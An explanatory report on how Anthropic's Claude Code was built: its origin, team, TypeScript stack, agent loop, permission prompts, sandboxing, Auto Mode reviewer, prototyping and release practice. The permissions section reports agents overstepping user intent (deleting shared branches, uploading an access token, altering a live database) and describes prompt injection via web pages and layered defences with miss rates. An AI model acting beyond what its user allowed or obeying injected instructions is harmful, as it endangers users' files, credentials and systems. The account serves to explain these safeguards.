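# Gergely Orosz's "How Claude Code is built" and Boris Cherny's account of the team

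## The article, the people interviewed and the origin of Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding tool made by Anthropic, an American AI company. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and Anthropic's language model, Claude, reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until the task is done. Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning a language model that uses tools repeatedly and chooses each step itself. Claude Code first ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic released a research preview in February 2025 and opened the tool to the general public that May.

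Four months later, on 23 September 2025, *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) described how a small team had made the tool. Gergely Orosz is a former engineering manager at Uber who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about how technology companies build software. He interviewed Boris Cherny, who wrote the first prototype; Sid Bidasaria, the second engineer on the project; and Cat Wu, its founding product manager.

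The article is an insider account, because all three interviewees worked on the product and most of the figures come from the company that sells it. Orosz uses Claude Code himself and writes that he finishes work considerably faster with it. Non-subscribers can read the article up to the start of its fourth part, on the design of the terminal interface. Only paying readers can see the rest and the comments, where other engineers might have raised objections.

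Cherny has told the story many times since, so the versions can be partly checked against each other. He retold it to Orosz in March 2026, on The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), and to the journalist Casey Newton in May, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) On 7 July 2026 Anthropic published its own history, "The Making of Claude Code", which includes accounts from many more employees and some early customers. The next day the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 retold it at length in *亲历者讲述* (2026). Cherny is the main source for most of these versions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, and the points where they disagree are more useful.

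### Clyde

Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024. He had spent seven years at Meta, where he ended up in charge of code quality for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and he had written a book on the programming language TypeScript. One of his first acts at Anthropic was to submit a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that a colleague reviews before it goes into the shared code. Adam Wolff, the engineer who was helping him settle in, rejected it only because Cherny had written it by hand when he could have used Clyde.

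Clyde was an internal command-line tool. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that it was research code in Python, took about 40 seconds to start, and needed half a day of his time to work out the right options. He then pasted in the description of a problem, and Clyde produced a working pull request at the first attempt. The change was only five to ten lines, by Anthropic's account, but the AI tools Cherny knew could only complete the line he was typing.

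Most accounts leave out the history of Clyde, which 字母榜 takes from Anthropic's feature (where the name is "clide"). Dawn Drain joined Anthropic in 2021 and spent most of her first three years trying to get Claude to write code as well as she did, starting with single short functions. In 2022 Anthropic built a coding assistant as an extension for the editor VS Code. It could suggest changes in a chat but could not open files or run tests. Researchers then gave the model a persistent command line inside a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer, so that it could run its code and see the output. By 2023 they were adding search. Drain also spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, which list the lines that a change deletes and adds.

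Clyde came after this work. It was awkward, but some people at Anthropic did remarkable things with it. Drain once used it to answer a question about a folder containing far more text than the model could take in at once, by dividing the job among a hundred copies of Claude Haiku, a smaller model. Wolff added an early agent feature. Cherny remembers Clyde as "not agentic", so either he encountered it before that feature existed or he never used the feature.

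Claude Code was only partly an accident. Anthropic had chosen to work on coding before Cherny arrived, but nobody had planned a product for the terminal. Cherny likes to stress the accident, and in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* he says that nobody asked him to build a command-line tool. In the same answer he says that Anthropic had long bet on coding as the path to safe artificial general intelligence, with the model learning first to code, then to use tools, then to use computers. Ben Mann, a co-founder, had started a group called Labs in January 2024 because he saw that no one was yet offering a coding agent that could do real work. When Cherny joined Labs, he proposed a modest tool for checking code, and Mann told him to try something bigger.

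### What music am I listening to?

Cherny wanted to learn how to use Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' programs send text to Claude and get its replies. He wrote a small client that ran in the terminal because he did not want to build windows and buttons for an experiment. A client, here, is the program on the user's machine that shows the interface, calls the model and carries out any actions specified in the model's replies. The first version took no actions and was just a chatbot, because, as he later put it, that was what he thought AI was.

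Tool use had just become available in the API. To use it, a developer sends the model a list of tools, and the model can respond with a request to run one. The client runs the tool and returns the output for the model to use in its next step. Cherny supplied only bash, the command language of the terminal, without much idea of what it would be useful for. Then he asked Claude what music he was listening to. Claude queried his music player by writing a few lines of AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs on a Mac. Cherny did not know AppleScript, and he told Platformer that he would not have thought to answer the question by writing code.

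Accounts of this episode do not quite match. In Orosz's newsletter article, Cherny's prototype uses AppleScript first, and the idea of giving it wider powers in the terminal comes only after a conversation with Wu, who was studying how agents use computers. In the 2026 podcast, the bash tool comes first, the model itself chooses to use AppleScript, and Wu is not mentioned. In Anthropic's history, Claude takes a screenshot of Apple Music and reads the title from it. Cherny has said that there were a couple of versions of the demonstration, which would explain the screenshot. It remains unclear whether AppleScript or the bash tool came first, which affects how much credit Wu should get.

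A tool for editing files came next. With those two tools the chatbot could change a program, run it, read the error message and try again, which is most of what a coding agent does.

Cherny said on The Pragmatic Engineer that developers at the time treated the model as a component. They wrote an ordinary program, left one function blank and had the AI fill it. In a code editor with autocomplete, for example, the editor decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with the answer, and the model only completes the line. Cherny thinks this wastes the model. He advises developers to give it tools, let it run and write programs, and not "try to put it in a box". The music question illustrates this, since no one had to write a function for finding out what song was playing. He calls the idea a corollary of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation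 that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

One success with a music player does not prove such a rule, but it fits what Cherny calls a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do things for which nobody had built a product. Mann describes the same period a little differently in Anthropic's history. In his view, the right approach was to build something that worked 20 or 30 percent of the time and wait for the next models to raise that to 80 and then 90. If Mann is right, the early tool was ahead of the model in many tasks, which matters for understanding its reception.

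Few colleagues saw the point at first. Cherny posted the demonstration of the tool, then called Claude CLI, on the company's Slack, and remembers getting two reactions. Anthropic's history puts the number at two or three, and the podcast notes for The AI Native Dev's *Inside Anthropic* (2026) put it at six. But the next day Cherny found a colleague, Robert Boyce, writing code with the tool in the office. He started working on it at weekends.

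### Use inside Anthropic

In November 2024, two months after the first prototype, the team had a version ready for dogfooding, the common practice at software companies of having staff use a product at work before or alongside customers. The adoption figures that people quote from then on refer to different groups.

| Date | Group | Share using Claude Code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024, first day | Anthropic's Engineering team | around 20% | Orosz |
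| November 2024, fifth day | Anthropic's Engineering team | 50% | Orosz |
| September 2025 | Anthropic's engineers who write code | more than 80%, day to day | Orosz |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's technical employees | "pretty much 100%", every day | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's sales team | about half | The Pragmatic Engineer |

The figures for the first week may include people who tried the tool once out of curiosity. The later figures for engineers and technical staff cover regular use, a stricter test, and by then the engineering department had roughly doubled in size. The two figures from March 2026 are estimates that Cherny gave in conversation. Even so, the upward trend is clear. In *Claude Code*, a 2025 interview with Cherny and Wu on the podcast Latent Space, Cherny recalled that the chart of daily internal users was "vertical" for days.

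Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, found this odd enough to ask whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Cherny says he told him no and said that people were voting with their feet. There is no reason to doubt this, but Anthropic's engineers were not a neutral sample. They had chosen to work at an AI company, and a reviewer there had already sent back a pull request because a human wrote it. Some engineers also had good reasons for not adopting the tool. Tristan Hume, who worked on performance, needed code for accelerator chips that had no public documentation, and he found early Claude Code too weak for all but a narrow set of tasks.

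Cherny intended Claude Code only for software engineers, hence the name, but Wu was soon using it to analyse data and draw charts. By March 2026, Cherny estimated that use among non-technical staff was also approaching 100%. He told Platformer about a customer who had installed a terminal to do a tax return.

### From one engineer to a team

Accounts differ on how long Cherny worked alone. He said on the 2026 podcast that "it was just me the first three months". According to the newsletter article, he was alone for about two months, until Bidasaria joined Anthropic in November 2024, came across the early version and liked it. According to Anthropic's history, Bidasaria had been in Labs since August 2024, before Cherny, and the first developers were the two of them plus "a little bit" of Mann. Wu also names all three as the original team. Most likely, Cherny wrote the prototype by himself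 and had help from some point in the autumn. His figure of three months seems to be rounded from memory.

In October, when Cherny was spending almost all his time on the tool, he went every week to Raphael Lee, who ran engineering in Labs, to ask for more people. Wolff, who became the team's first manager, resisted because he expected a larger group to over-design the product and spend its days in meetings. Cherny has since conceded that the team's small size helped, because they had too few people for an elaborate design and had to rely on Claude. In December the project got formal approval, and six or seven people from Labs and other teams spent two weeks on a final push, building the login process among other things. Orosz counts about ten engineers by July 2025 and around a dozen by the time of his article, along with product managers, designers and data scientists.

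### The decision to release

Orosz reports that Anthropic debated internally whether to release Claude Code at all. In the podcast, he gives the obvious argument against releasing it, which is that it was making Anthropic's own engineers much more productive and a release would give everyone else the same benefit. Amodei and Mike Krieger, then the chief product officer, were both at the meeting where the decision was made.

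Cherny says Anthropic released Claude Code "so that we can study safety in the wild". He describes several levels of studying a model's safety. Researchers can work on the model itself, by training it to behave as intended or by examining its internal mechanisms. They can run artificial tests on it, which he compares to watching something in a petri dish. Or they can see what it does, and what goes wrong, when large numbers of people use it for real work. He says this last kind of study has allowed Anthropic to make the model much safer, but he gives no example or measurement. A more immediate risk was that an agent on someone's own computer could delete their files, so the team used a permission prompt, which asks the user before the agent takes any action not already allowed.

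Safety was one reason among several for releasing Claude Code, and it is the one Cherny now puts first. He gave that explanation a year after the launch. In the Latent Space interview, only months after the launch, he had described looking at the chart of internal users and concluding, "We got to give this to external people". In Platformer, he says that having a coding product helps Anthropic study safety and build better coding models. Fortune (2026) adds a commercial reason: Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and technical customers were a good group on which to test a product before offering its abilities to a wider public. Anthropic could have had all of these reasons at once, and there are no published minutes of the meeting to show how much each one counted.

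The public took to the tool more slowly than its later success suggests. Orosz writes that it took the developer world by storm, with usage up more than tenfold in three months, but he counts from May 2025, and the research preview had come out in February. In Anthropic's history, Wu recalls that early testers liked the idea but ran into a lot of bugs. A few people were enthusiastic at once. Austin Ray, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, decided within five minutes that it would change everything and went from desk to desk getting colleagues to install it. Others found that it could not yet do their work. According to Anthropic's history, the turning point was the release of the Claude 4 models, in the same month as the tool's general release. The early program had to wait for a better model, much as Mann had expected.

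Revenue grew quickly after that. By September 2025 Claude Code's run-rate revenue, which projects current sales over twelve months, was more than $500 million. The later revenue figures cover everything Anthropic sells. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), the company's annual rate was $47 billion in May 2026 and passed $65 billion in July. Cherny said in an interview, summarised in May by 虎嗅网's *Anthropic Claude Code负责人* (2026), that demand for Claude Code had grown 80-fold in a year. That figure is for demand rather than revenue, and the summary gives no unit for it.

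Cherny insists that the money is secondary. He told Orosz in March 2026 that Anthropic is a safety lab and that "product is this kind of thing tacked on to the side" to serve the research. That description is hard to reconcile with sales on this scale, although it may well have been accurate in 2024, when, by his account, the company was unsure whether it wanted products at all. His concern about the technology seems to be personal and to predate the product. He said he reads a lot of science fiction and knows "how bad this thing can go", which was part of why he chose Anthropic over the other labs. In the May interview he agreed with an estimate by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of a 60% chance that models will begin to improve themselves by 2028. He considers safety the central task in that process, and Claude Code, which now writes its own code, an early step in it.

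## The software stack, the program around the model and the permission system

Most of the language, libraries and build tools behind Claude Code would be familiar to anyone who builds websites. The team writes the program in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what kind of data each variable holds. For the interface it uses React, a library for describing a screen as a set of components, such as a text box or a list. React normally draws web pages, but another library, Ink, lets it draw in a terminal. A layout engine called Yoga works out where each component goes. Bun, a set of JavaScript tools, runs the tests and compiles the code into a finished program. In 2025 users installed that program through npm, the most popular package manager for JavaScript, and ran it on Node, which executes JavaScript outside a browser.

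Orosz lists TypeScript, React, Ink and npm as parts of Claude Code's stack. Cherny explained the roles of Ink and Bun in the Latent Space interview *Claude Code*, and Star History's *The 65 Open Source Packages That Power Claude Code* confirms that the program uses Yoga. In 2025 Cherny said that the team used Bun to build and test the program but not yet to run it. By March 2026 Bun had replaced Node for running it as well, according to the source-code review *Claude Code is 513K lines of TypeScript* (2026).

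The team chose TypeScript and React because Claude was already good at them. It calls such technology "on distribution", meaning that the model has seen plenty of it in training. Claude Code writes much of its own code, so a language that Claude handled badly would have slowed every later change. But the stack also suited Cherny, a TypeScript expert, so it is hard to tell how much the model's strengths decided the choice.

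Consistent code helps a model as well as popular technology. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that when a company abandons a migration halfway, its code contains two or three frameworks for the same job, and a model may pick the wrong one, as a new employee might. Claude Code's stack has also become less ordinary over time. By March 2026 the team was using a heavily modified copy of Ink, which Claude cannot have learned from public examples the way it learned React.

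### Drawing the screen

A terminal cannot display React components because it only displays characters and responds to ANSI escape codes, short sequences that move the cursor or change a colour. The codes date from the 1970s. Cherny complains that no good specification exists and that every terminal behaves a little differently. He compares the work to building websites when each browser had its own quirks.

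In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in January, Chris Lloyd, an engineer on the team, said people should think of Claude Code as "a small game engine" and described how an update reaches the screen. When a test finishes and the program has to add a line with the result, for example, React first builds a scene graph, a tree of everything that should be on the screen. The program then lays out the elements, turns them into a grid of characters and compares that grid with the previous one. It generates escape codes from the differences, so the terminal does not have to redraw everything. Each frame has a budget of about 16 milliseconds, or roughly 60 frames a second, and the steps after the scene graph get about five of those milliseconds.

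### A loop and a few tools

Orosz calls the Claude Code client a lightweight shell on top of the Claude model, meaning that it has few modules and little business logic (the rules by which a program itself decides what to do next). In March 2026, Cherny similarly described it as a core loop, a few tools that the team keeps adding and deleting, the terminal interface, and many pieces for security.

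*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop through the program's source code, using a request to fix a failing test as its example. The client sends the model the conversation so far, the project's instructions and the list of tools, and Claude asks to run the test. The client checks whether this is allowed, runs the test if it is, and calls the model again with the output. Claude might next ask to read a file, then to edit it, then to run the test again. The turn ends when Claude replies with text and no tool request.

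Claude decides that a failing test calls for reading a file, and nothing in the client's loop specifies this. Some other systems put more of the decisions in the program. Developers using LangGraph, a framework for building agents, lay out the possible steps in advance as a graph. Devin, a rival coding agent, keeps explicit plans and task lists.

Cherny traces the design to an Anthropic product principle, "do the simple thing first". The team considered elaborate architectures for memory and then shipped a text file, CLAUDE.md, which the client reads automatically.

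Code search followed the same pattern. An agent working on a large project has to find the few relevant files among thousands, and the research papers Cherny was reading all seemed to recommend retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, a program converts each piece of code in advance into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the embeddings in a vector database. To answer a question, it fetches the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Cherny built a version with the database on the user's machine and the embedding model in the cloud.

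The index worked fairly well, but it fell behind the code, so the search could not find a function that had just been written. It also raised the question of who could read it, and how to stop, for example, a rogue IT employee from using it to see a colleague's data. The team tried other methods, including having the model index the whole project recursively, and settled on glob and grep, two old and simple forms of search. Glob finds files whose names match a pattern, and grep finds lines that contain a given piece of text. Claude chooses what to search for, looks at the results and searches again if necessary.

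Part of the inspiration came from Instagram, where the editor's command for jumping to a function's definition was often broken. Engineers there searched for the function's name followed by an opening bracket instead, and Cherny found that this worked for the model too. Searching the files directly means there is no index to keep current or secure. It also takes extra steps, since the model has to look for things an index might have supplied at once. Cherny says the method "outperformed everything", but he gives no measurements, so his account explains the decision but doesn't prove that RAG is worse for code in general.

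### Half a million lines

Outsiders could check the "lightweight shell" description on 31 March 2026. Chandel's *Claude Code Under the Hood* recounts how Anthropic accidentally included a source map in an npm package. A source map links a compressed program to its original code so that developers can find errors. This one pointed to an archive of readable TypeScript, and someone posted the discovery on X.

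The archive held about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files. One review counted 43 built-in tools, excluding experimental ones. Liu and colleagues counted up to 54, of which 19 are always present and the rest depend on settings and the type of user.

According to a widely repeated figure, 1.6% of this code makes AI decisions and the other 98.4% supports that part. If that is right, the decision-making part is roughly 8,000 lines. Liu and colleagues attribute the split to community analysis and call it an estimate, but their online repository, also titled *Dive into Claude Code*, states it as fact. The more cautious wording is better, since the split depends heavily on which lines one counts as decision logic. The share of lines also doesn't measure how much each part contributes to the result.

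Their own reading of the code is better evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. The loop is simple, and most of the code is in the systems around it, which handle permissions, extensions, stored sessions and delegating work to subagents (further copies of the agent, each with its own conversation). *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents, rates Claude Code's multi-agent system as the most sophisticated of the group. Even the loop has a good deal of code for recovering from errors. For example, it can retry up to three times when a reply hits the length limit, or switch to another model when the first one fails.

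Claude Code's handling of long conversations became more complex between 2025 and March 2026. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the client has to shorten long conversations. In 2025 Cherny said the team had tried several methods, such as cutting old messages, and had settled on the simplest, asking Claude for a summary. The code of March 2026 has five methods, some of them behind feature switches, which run in sequence before every call to the model. The client first replaces oversized tool results with references, then trims old history, then compresses in finer steps, then shows the model a collapsed view of the conversation. It asks Claude for a summary only if the text is still too long.

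The central loop and the decision to let the model do the planning can therefore fairly be called simple, but the whole product cannot, at least by 2026. Orosz already noted in 2025 that dozens of features added to the complexity. The simple loop may even be one reason the program is so large, because if the model can choose almost any command, the client has to handle almost any output and be ready to stop almost any action.

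The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the client sends to the model along with the user's request. In July 2026 Thariq Shihipar reported, in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, that the team had removed over 80% of it for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. The old prompt included a rule to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. That rule stopped older models from filling code with wrong comments, but it was a bad rule for complicated code and could contradict the user's request. The team replaced it with an instruction to match the comments and style of the surrounding code.

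Some of the missing text has moved elsewhere. The instructions for code review and verification are now in separate files, called skills, which Claude opens when needed, and the full descriptions of some tools load only on request. So the newer models rely on more guidance than the size of the cut suggests. Still, the cut supports Cherny's view that rules written for one model can hinder the next.

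### Asking before acting

Anthropic has been slower to leave safety to the model's judgement. Orosz calls the permission system the most complex part of Claude Code. The system matters in large part because Claude Code runs directly on the user's computer, where the agent can reach the user's real files. The team considered running it in the cloud or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, but chose to run it locally because that was simpler.

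Safety objections nearly stopped the project. Cherny recalls that in September 2024, around the first internal release, Anthropic's safety teams said that letting a model run terminal commands was unsafe and that the problem might have no solution. He and Mann came up with the permission prompt to address these concerns.

Users can allow an action once, for the session or from then on. They can also list patterns for commands that they always want to allow or block. In the version that Liu and colleagues studied, a rule that blocks an action overrides any rule that allows it, and the program asks the user about actions that no rule covers. The client applies these rules in code that is separate from the model, so Claude cannot get around them by arguing. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises companies to regard permission rules as controls and instructions in a project file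 as only preferences.

Some commands need no permission prompt. The client analyses each command before running it, and classifiers, models trained to tell safe commands from unsafe ones, also check it. Anthropic has approved some standard utilities in advance because they can only read. Cherny says the list is shorter than one might expect because several harmless-looking utilities have options that let them do much more.

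Anthropic keeps an internal log of what has gone wrong, and John Hughes gives some examples in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are parallel versions of the code, from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. In each case the model was working on the user's request but went further than the user intended.

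Prompt injection is a different danger because it involves an attacker. The attacker hides instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it will delete files or send data elsewhere. In March 2026, Cherny described three layers of defence. Anthropic trains the model to resist such instructions. Classifiers check for signs of an attack while the agent runs and block the request if they find any. A subagent reads the web page and passes on a summary, so the main agent does not see the original text.

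He compares this to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and their failures were unrelated, only one in a thousand would get through all three. But these layers are not fully independent, because they all rely on trained models, and text that misleads one may well mislead another.

### When people stop reading the prompts

A permission prompt gives no protection if the user approves it without reading it. Users approved 93% of prompts according to the Auto Mode article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most of the requests were probably routine, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than permission prompts.

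Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so programmers with real data at stake might refuse more often. That difference is less likely to explain the decline within a session, which is what one would expect if people tire of being asked.

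Anthropic's first response was sandboxing, which came out in October 2025, a month after Orosz's article. The user sets boundaries in advance, and Claude works inside them without asking each time. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the operating system lets commands change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Both limits are needed, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, and an agent with unrestricted file access could undo the network restriction. *Beyond Permission Prompts* (2025), a third-party summary, reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%.

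Sandboxing partly reversed the earlier decision against isolation, though without the trouble of a full virtual machine. At the same time, Anthropic introduced a web version of Claude Code that runs in an isolated cloud environment. But users have to configure a sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to reach, and many preferred to turn off the permission prompts instead. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses them.

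Anthropic introduced Auto Mode for those users in early 2026. A second Claude model reviews the agent's actions in place of the human. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review, because version control can reverse a bad edit. For most other actions, the reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed action. It does not receive Claude's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about whatever was flagged. If the reviewer blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts the human to decide.

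At launch, Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Result after both checks |
|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from ordinary internal use | blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped | missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | missed 5.7% |

The 17% is based on a small sample, about nine cases, but these were the real mistakes that Auto Mode was meant to stop. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Hughes concedes that Auto Mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

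The August figures look better because they compare Auto Mode with how people actually behave, or at least how the paid testers did. Auto Mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. The published counts imply that 110 of the 1,053 commands, about one in ten, would have passed both the tester and the reviewer. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto Mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

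An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in Auto Mode. Most of this resistance comes from the models themselves, because attacks on the latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed.

On 14 August 2026 Auto Mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans, unless the user had chosen another setting. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

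## The to-do list feature and the release routine

On longer tasks, Claude Code displays a to-do list of the steps Claude has planned and finished, so that users who no longer approve each action can follow what it is doing. Cherny worked out how to display the list by building about 20 working prototypes with Claude Code in a few hours over two days. Orosz uses these prototypes as the main example in his article.

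The first prototype put the to-do list directly below Claude's latest tool call, and the second showed each update in line with the rest of the output. In the third and fourth, the list became a "pill", a small rectangle at the bottom of the terminal that users could expand. Cherny then tried a drawer that slid in from the side, then three versions that kept the list above the input box. In the last ten or so prototypes, he experimented with the spinner, the small animation that shows the program is busy. He finally attached the list to the spinner, where it was easiest to see, and the team released that version. Users then asked to see all the items, so the team added a shortcut, Ctrl+T, to show or hide the full list.

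Each prototype started with a prompt to Claude Code. Cherny tried the result himself and threw it away if it felt wrong. If he liked it, he showed it to colleagues, who sometimes told him it didn't work, and then to a wider group. Orosz writes that, with luck, two distinct prototypes used to take two days. His figure is an estimate from experience, and all 20 of Cherny's prototypes were ways of displaying one list, so many were probably small changes. The demand for a full list emerged only after release, even though Cherny had tried 20 prototypes.

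### Prototypes instead of documents

At many technology companies, a product manager writes a requirements document before anyone builds a feature. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that people on his team "don't really write stuff" and show each other prototypes instead. One reason is that few people at Anthropic have to agree on a feature. Another is that Wu used to manage engineers and would rather send a pull request than a document.

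Cherny's main argument is that teams can try many more ideas now that building takes less work. Before, they had to choose carefully because they could make only a few attempts. He reckons that at least half of his ideas are bad and that he can't tell which half until he tries them. He estimates that the spinner alone has gone through about 100 versions, of which perhaps 10 or 20 reached users.

The team used the same method on a much larger feature, agent teams, which came out in early 2026 and lets several copies of Claude divide a job and message each other. A few engineers worked on it for months, and Cherny thinks they tried hundreds of versions. He says they could never have arrived at the result from a drawing or a requirements document. Besides judging the feature by feel, the team ran internal tests in which Claude had to build something very complex, and the results improved a great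 deal when agent teams ran on the Opus 4.6 model. The team still released the feature as an optional preview, because so many agents working at once use a lot of computing.

Cherny's human colleagues could do without a written specification, but the agents that built plugins, which extend Claude Code, needed one. An engineer told an early version of agent teams to write the specification first and then split the work into tasks on a project board, and she left it running for a weekend. A couple of hundred agents completed about 100 tasks, and the team shipped more or less what they produced.

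### Sixty releases a day

In 2025, engineers published a new package inside Anthropic whenever they changed Claude Code, and everyone at the company used the internal version. Orosz reports 60 to 100 of these internal releases a day and about one external release. Around a dozen engineers each pushed about five pull requests a day that summer, which matches the lower figure. To reach 100, each would have needed more than eight, or other employees must have contributed. Orosz puts the norm at most technology companies at one or two pull requests per engineer a day.

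An internal release was therefore roughly one pull request, which might change only a few lines. The release count measures how often colleagues received something new to try, but it is a poor measure of how much the product changed.

Wolff, an engineer on the team, defends the pace in a conference talk, *Engineering at AI Speed*. He argues that once Claude has made coding take little effort, a team's only real advantage is how fast it learns. To learn fast, a team must be able to undo changes easily. Wolff recommends feature flags, which are switches that turn a feature off without a new release, and a release system that can quickly return users to an earlier version. He also tells teams to "unship", or remove, features that turn out badly.

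By July 2026, Anthropic formally required a new feature to reach a set number of active users among its staff, and keep enough of them, before public release, Wu explained in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Some early customers also test features. Wu, a product manager, saw little point in remote control, which lets people steer a session on their own computer from a phone, until many users told her they relied on it every night.

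### What staff notice and what they miss

Anthropic's employees are quick to report problems that affect their own work. At first, Claude Code ran all of Claude's commands one at a time in a single shell, the program that runs terminal commands. Wolff gave each command a new shell so that commands could run in parallel, and released the change to staff without support for their personal settings. The change lasted about a day. Programmers customise their shells heavily, and his colleagues told him the tool was useless to them without their shortcuts. He needed three weeks to find a solution, which was to record the user's settings once and replay them for every command.

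Staff were less help in finding bugs in the text cursor. Wolff had written his own code for handling typed text, about 300 lines with thorough tests, and it worked well until people abroad began using Claude Code. The cursor then ended up in the wrong place, because some characters take up two columns on the screen and an accented letter can be stored in two ways. The team fixed these bugs quickly, and Wolff still considers the module a huge win.

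His third example was a failure. Claude Code stored conversations in plain text files, which worked, but Wolff moved them to SQLite, a small database that runs inside a program. Less than a week later, users were complaining on GitHub that Claude Code would not start. The database library came in a different version for each type of computer, and Claude Code crashed if it couldn't find the right one. The team could not easily have seen this on its own machines, and Anthropic's security rules made it hard to set up a Windows computer for testing.

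Wolff made the database optional and kept going. He gave up when a colleague working on running several copies of Claude Code at once, which the database was meant to support, decided not to use it and showed him pages in SQLite's documentation about its limits. The team removed the database about two weeks after shipping it. Wolff points out that reversing quickly kept the damage small, but he also admits to poor due diligence. Some users lost a working tool while he discovered limits that were already documented.

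Cherny shortened the display of file reads because Claude was opening so many files that the list filled half the screen. The change took about 30 prototypes, a month of use by staff and another dozen or so fixes. Most outside users liked the result, but some wanted the detail back, so he went through two more versions with them on GitHub and made the display configurable. The month of use inside Anthropic had revealed bugs but not how much detail outside users wanted.

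Learning from outside users is harder. Cherny told The Pragmatic Engineer that for privacy reasons he can't open a user's logs when they report a bug, so the team depends heavily on what users choose to tell it.

### Checking the code in March 2026

At Meta, Cherny kept a spreadsheet of his code review comments. Once he had made the same comment three or four times, he wrote a lint rule, an automatic check that flags a particular pattern in code. In 2026 he was asking Claude to write the rule in the colleague's pull request. The team also uses type checkers, which verify that each variable holds the right kind of data.

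Claude runs the tests on its own changes, often writes new ones, and may start a second copy of Claude Code to see whether the program still works. Then Claude reviews the pull request. Cherny said this review catches "maybe like 80% of bugs". Claude fixes some of them and leaves the rest to a person. In March 2026, an engineer still had to review and approve every change.

The 80% is a rough guess, and it can only cover bugs that someone eventually found, so the true share is probably lower. On 9 March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a version of the reviewer for customers and gave more precise figures. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it adopted the system to 54% afterwards. The reviewer found something in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, compared with 31% of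 those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as wrong.

These numbers suggest that human reviewers had been skimming and that Claude's comments were mostly sound, but they don't show how many bugs remained. Anthropic put the average cost of a review at $15 to $25, so a team that merged 60 pull requests a day would pay roughly $900 to $1,500 a day at customer prices.

### What got through

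Six weeks later, on 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints about Claude Code to three changes. Users had been saying since early March that the tool had got worse.

| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent |
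| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive |
| New instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one test |

The second change is the strongest evidence against the routine. The client normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude has a record of why it took each step. The team wanted to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the client went on clearing it at every turn, and Claude kept working with less and less of that record.

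This bug got through several human and automated reviews, two kinds of tests and use by staff. It was easy to miss because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. Staff were also using a different build from the public, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later reran its code reviewer on the faulty pull requests, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 missed it.

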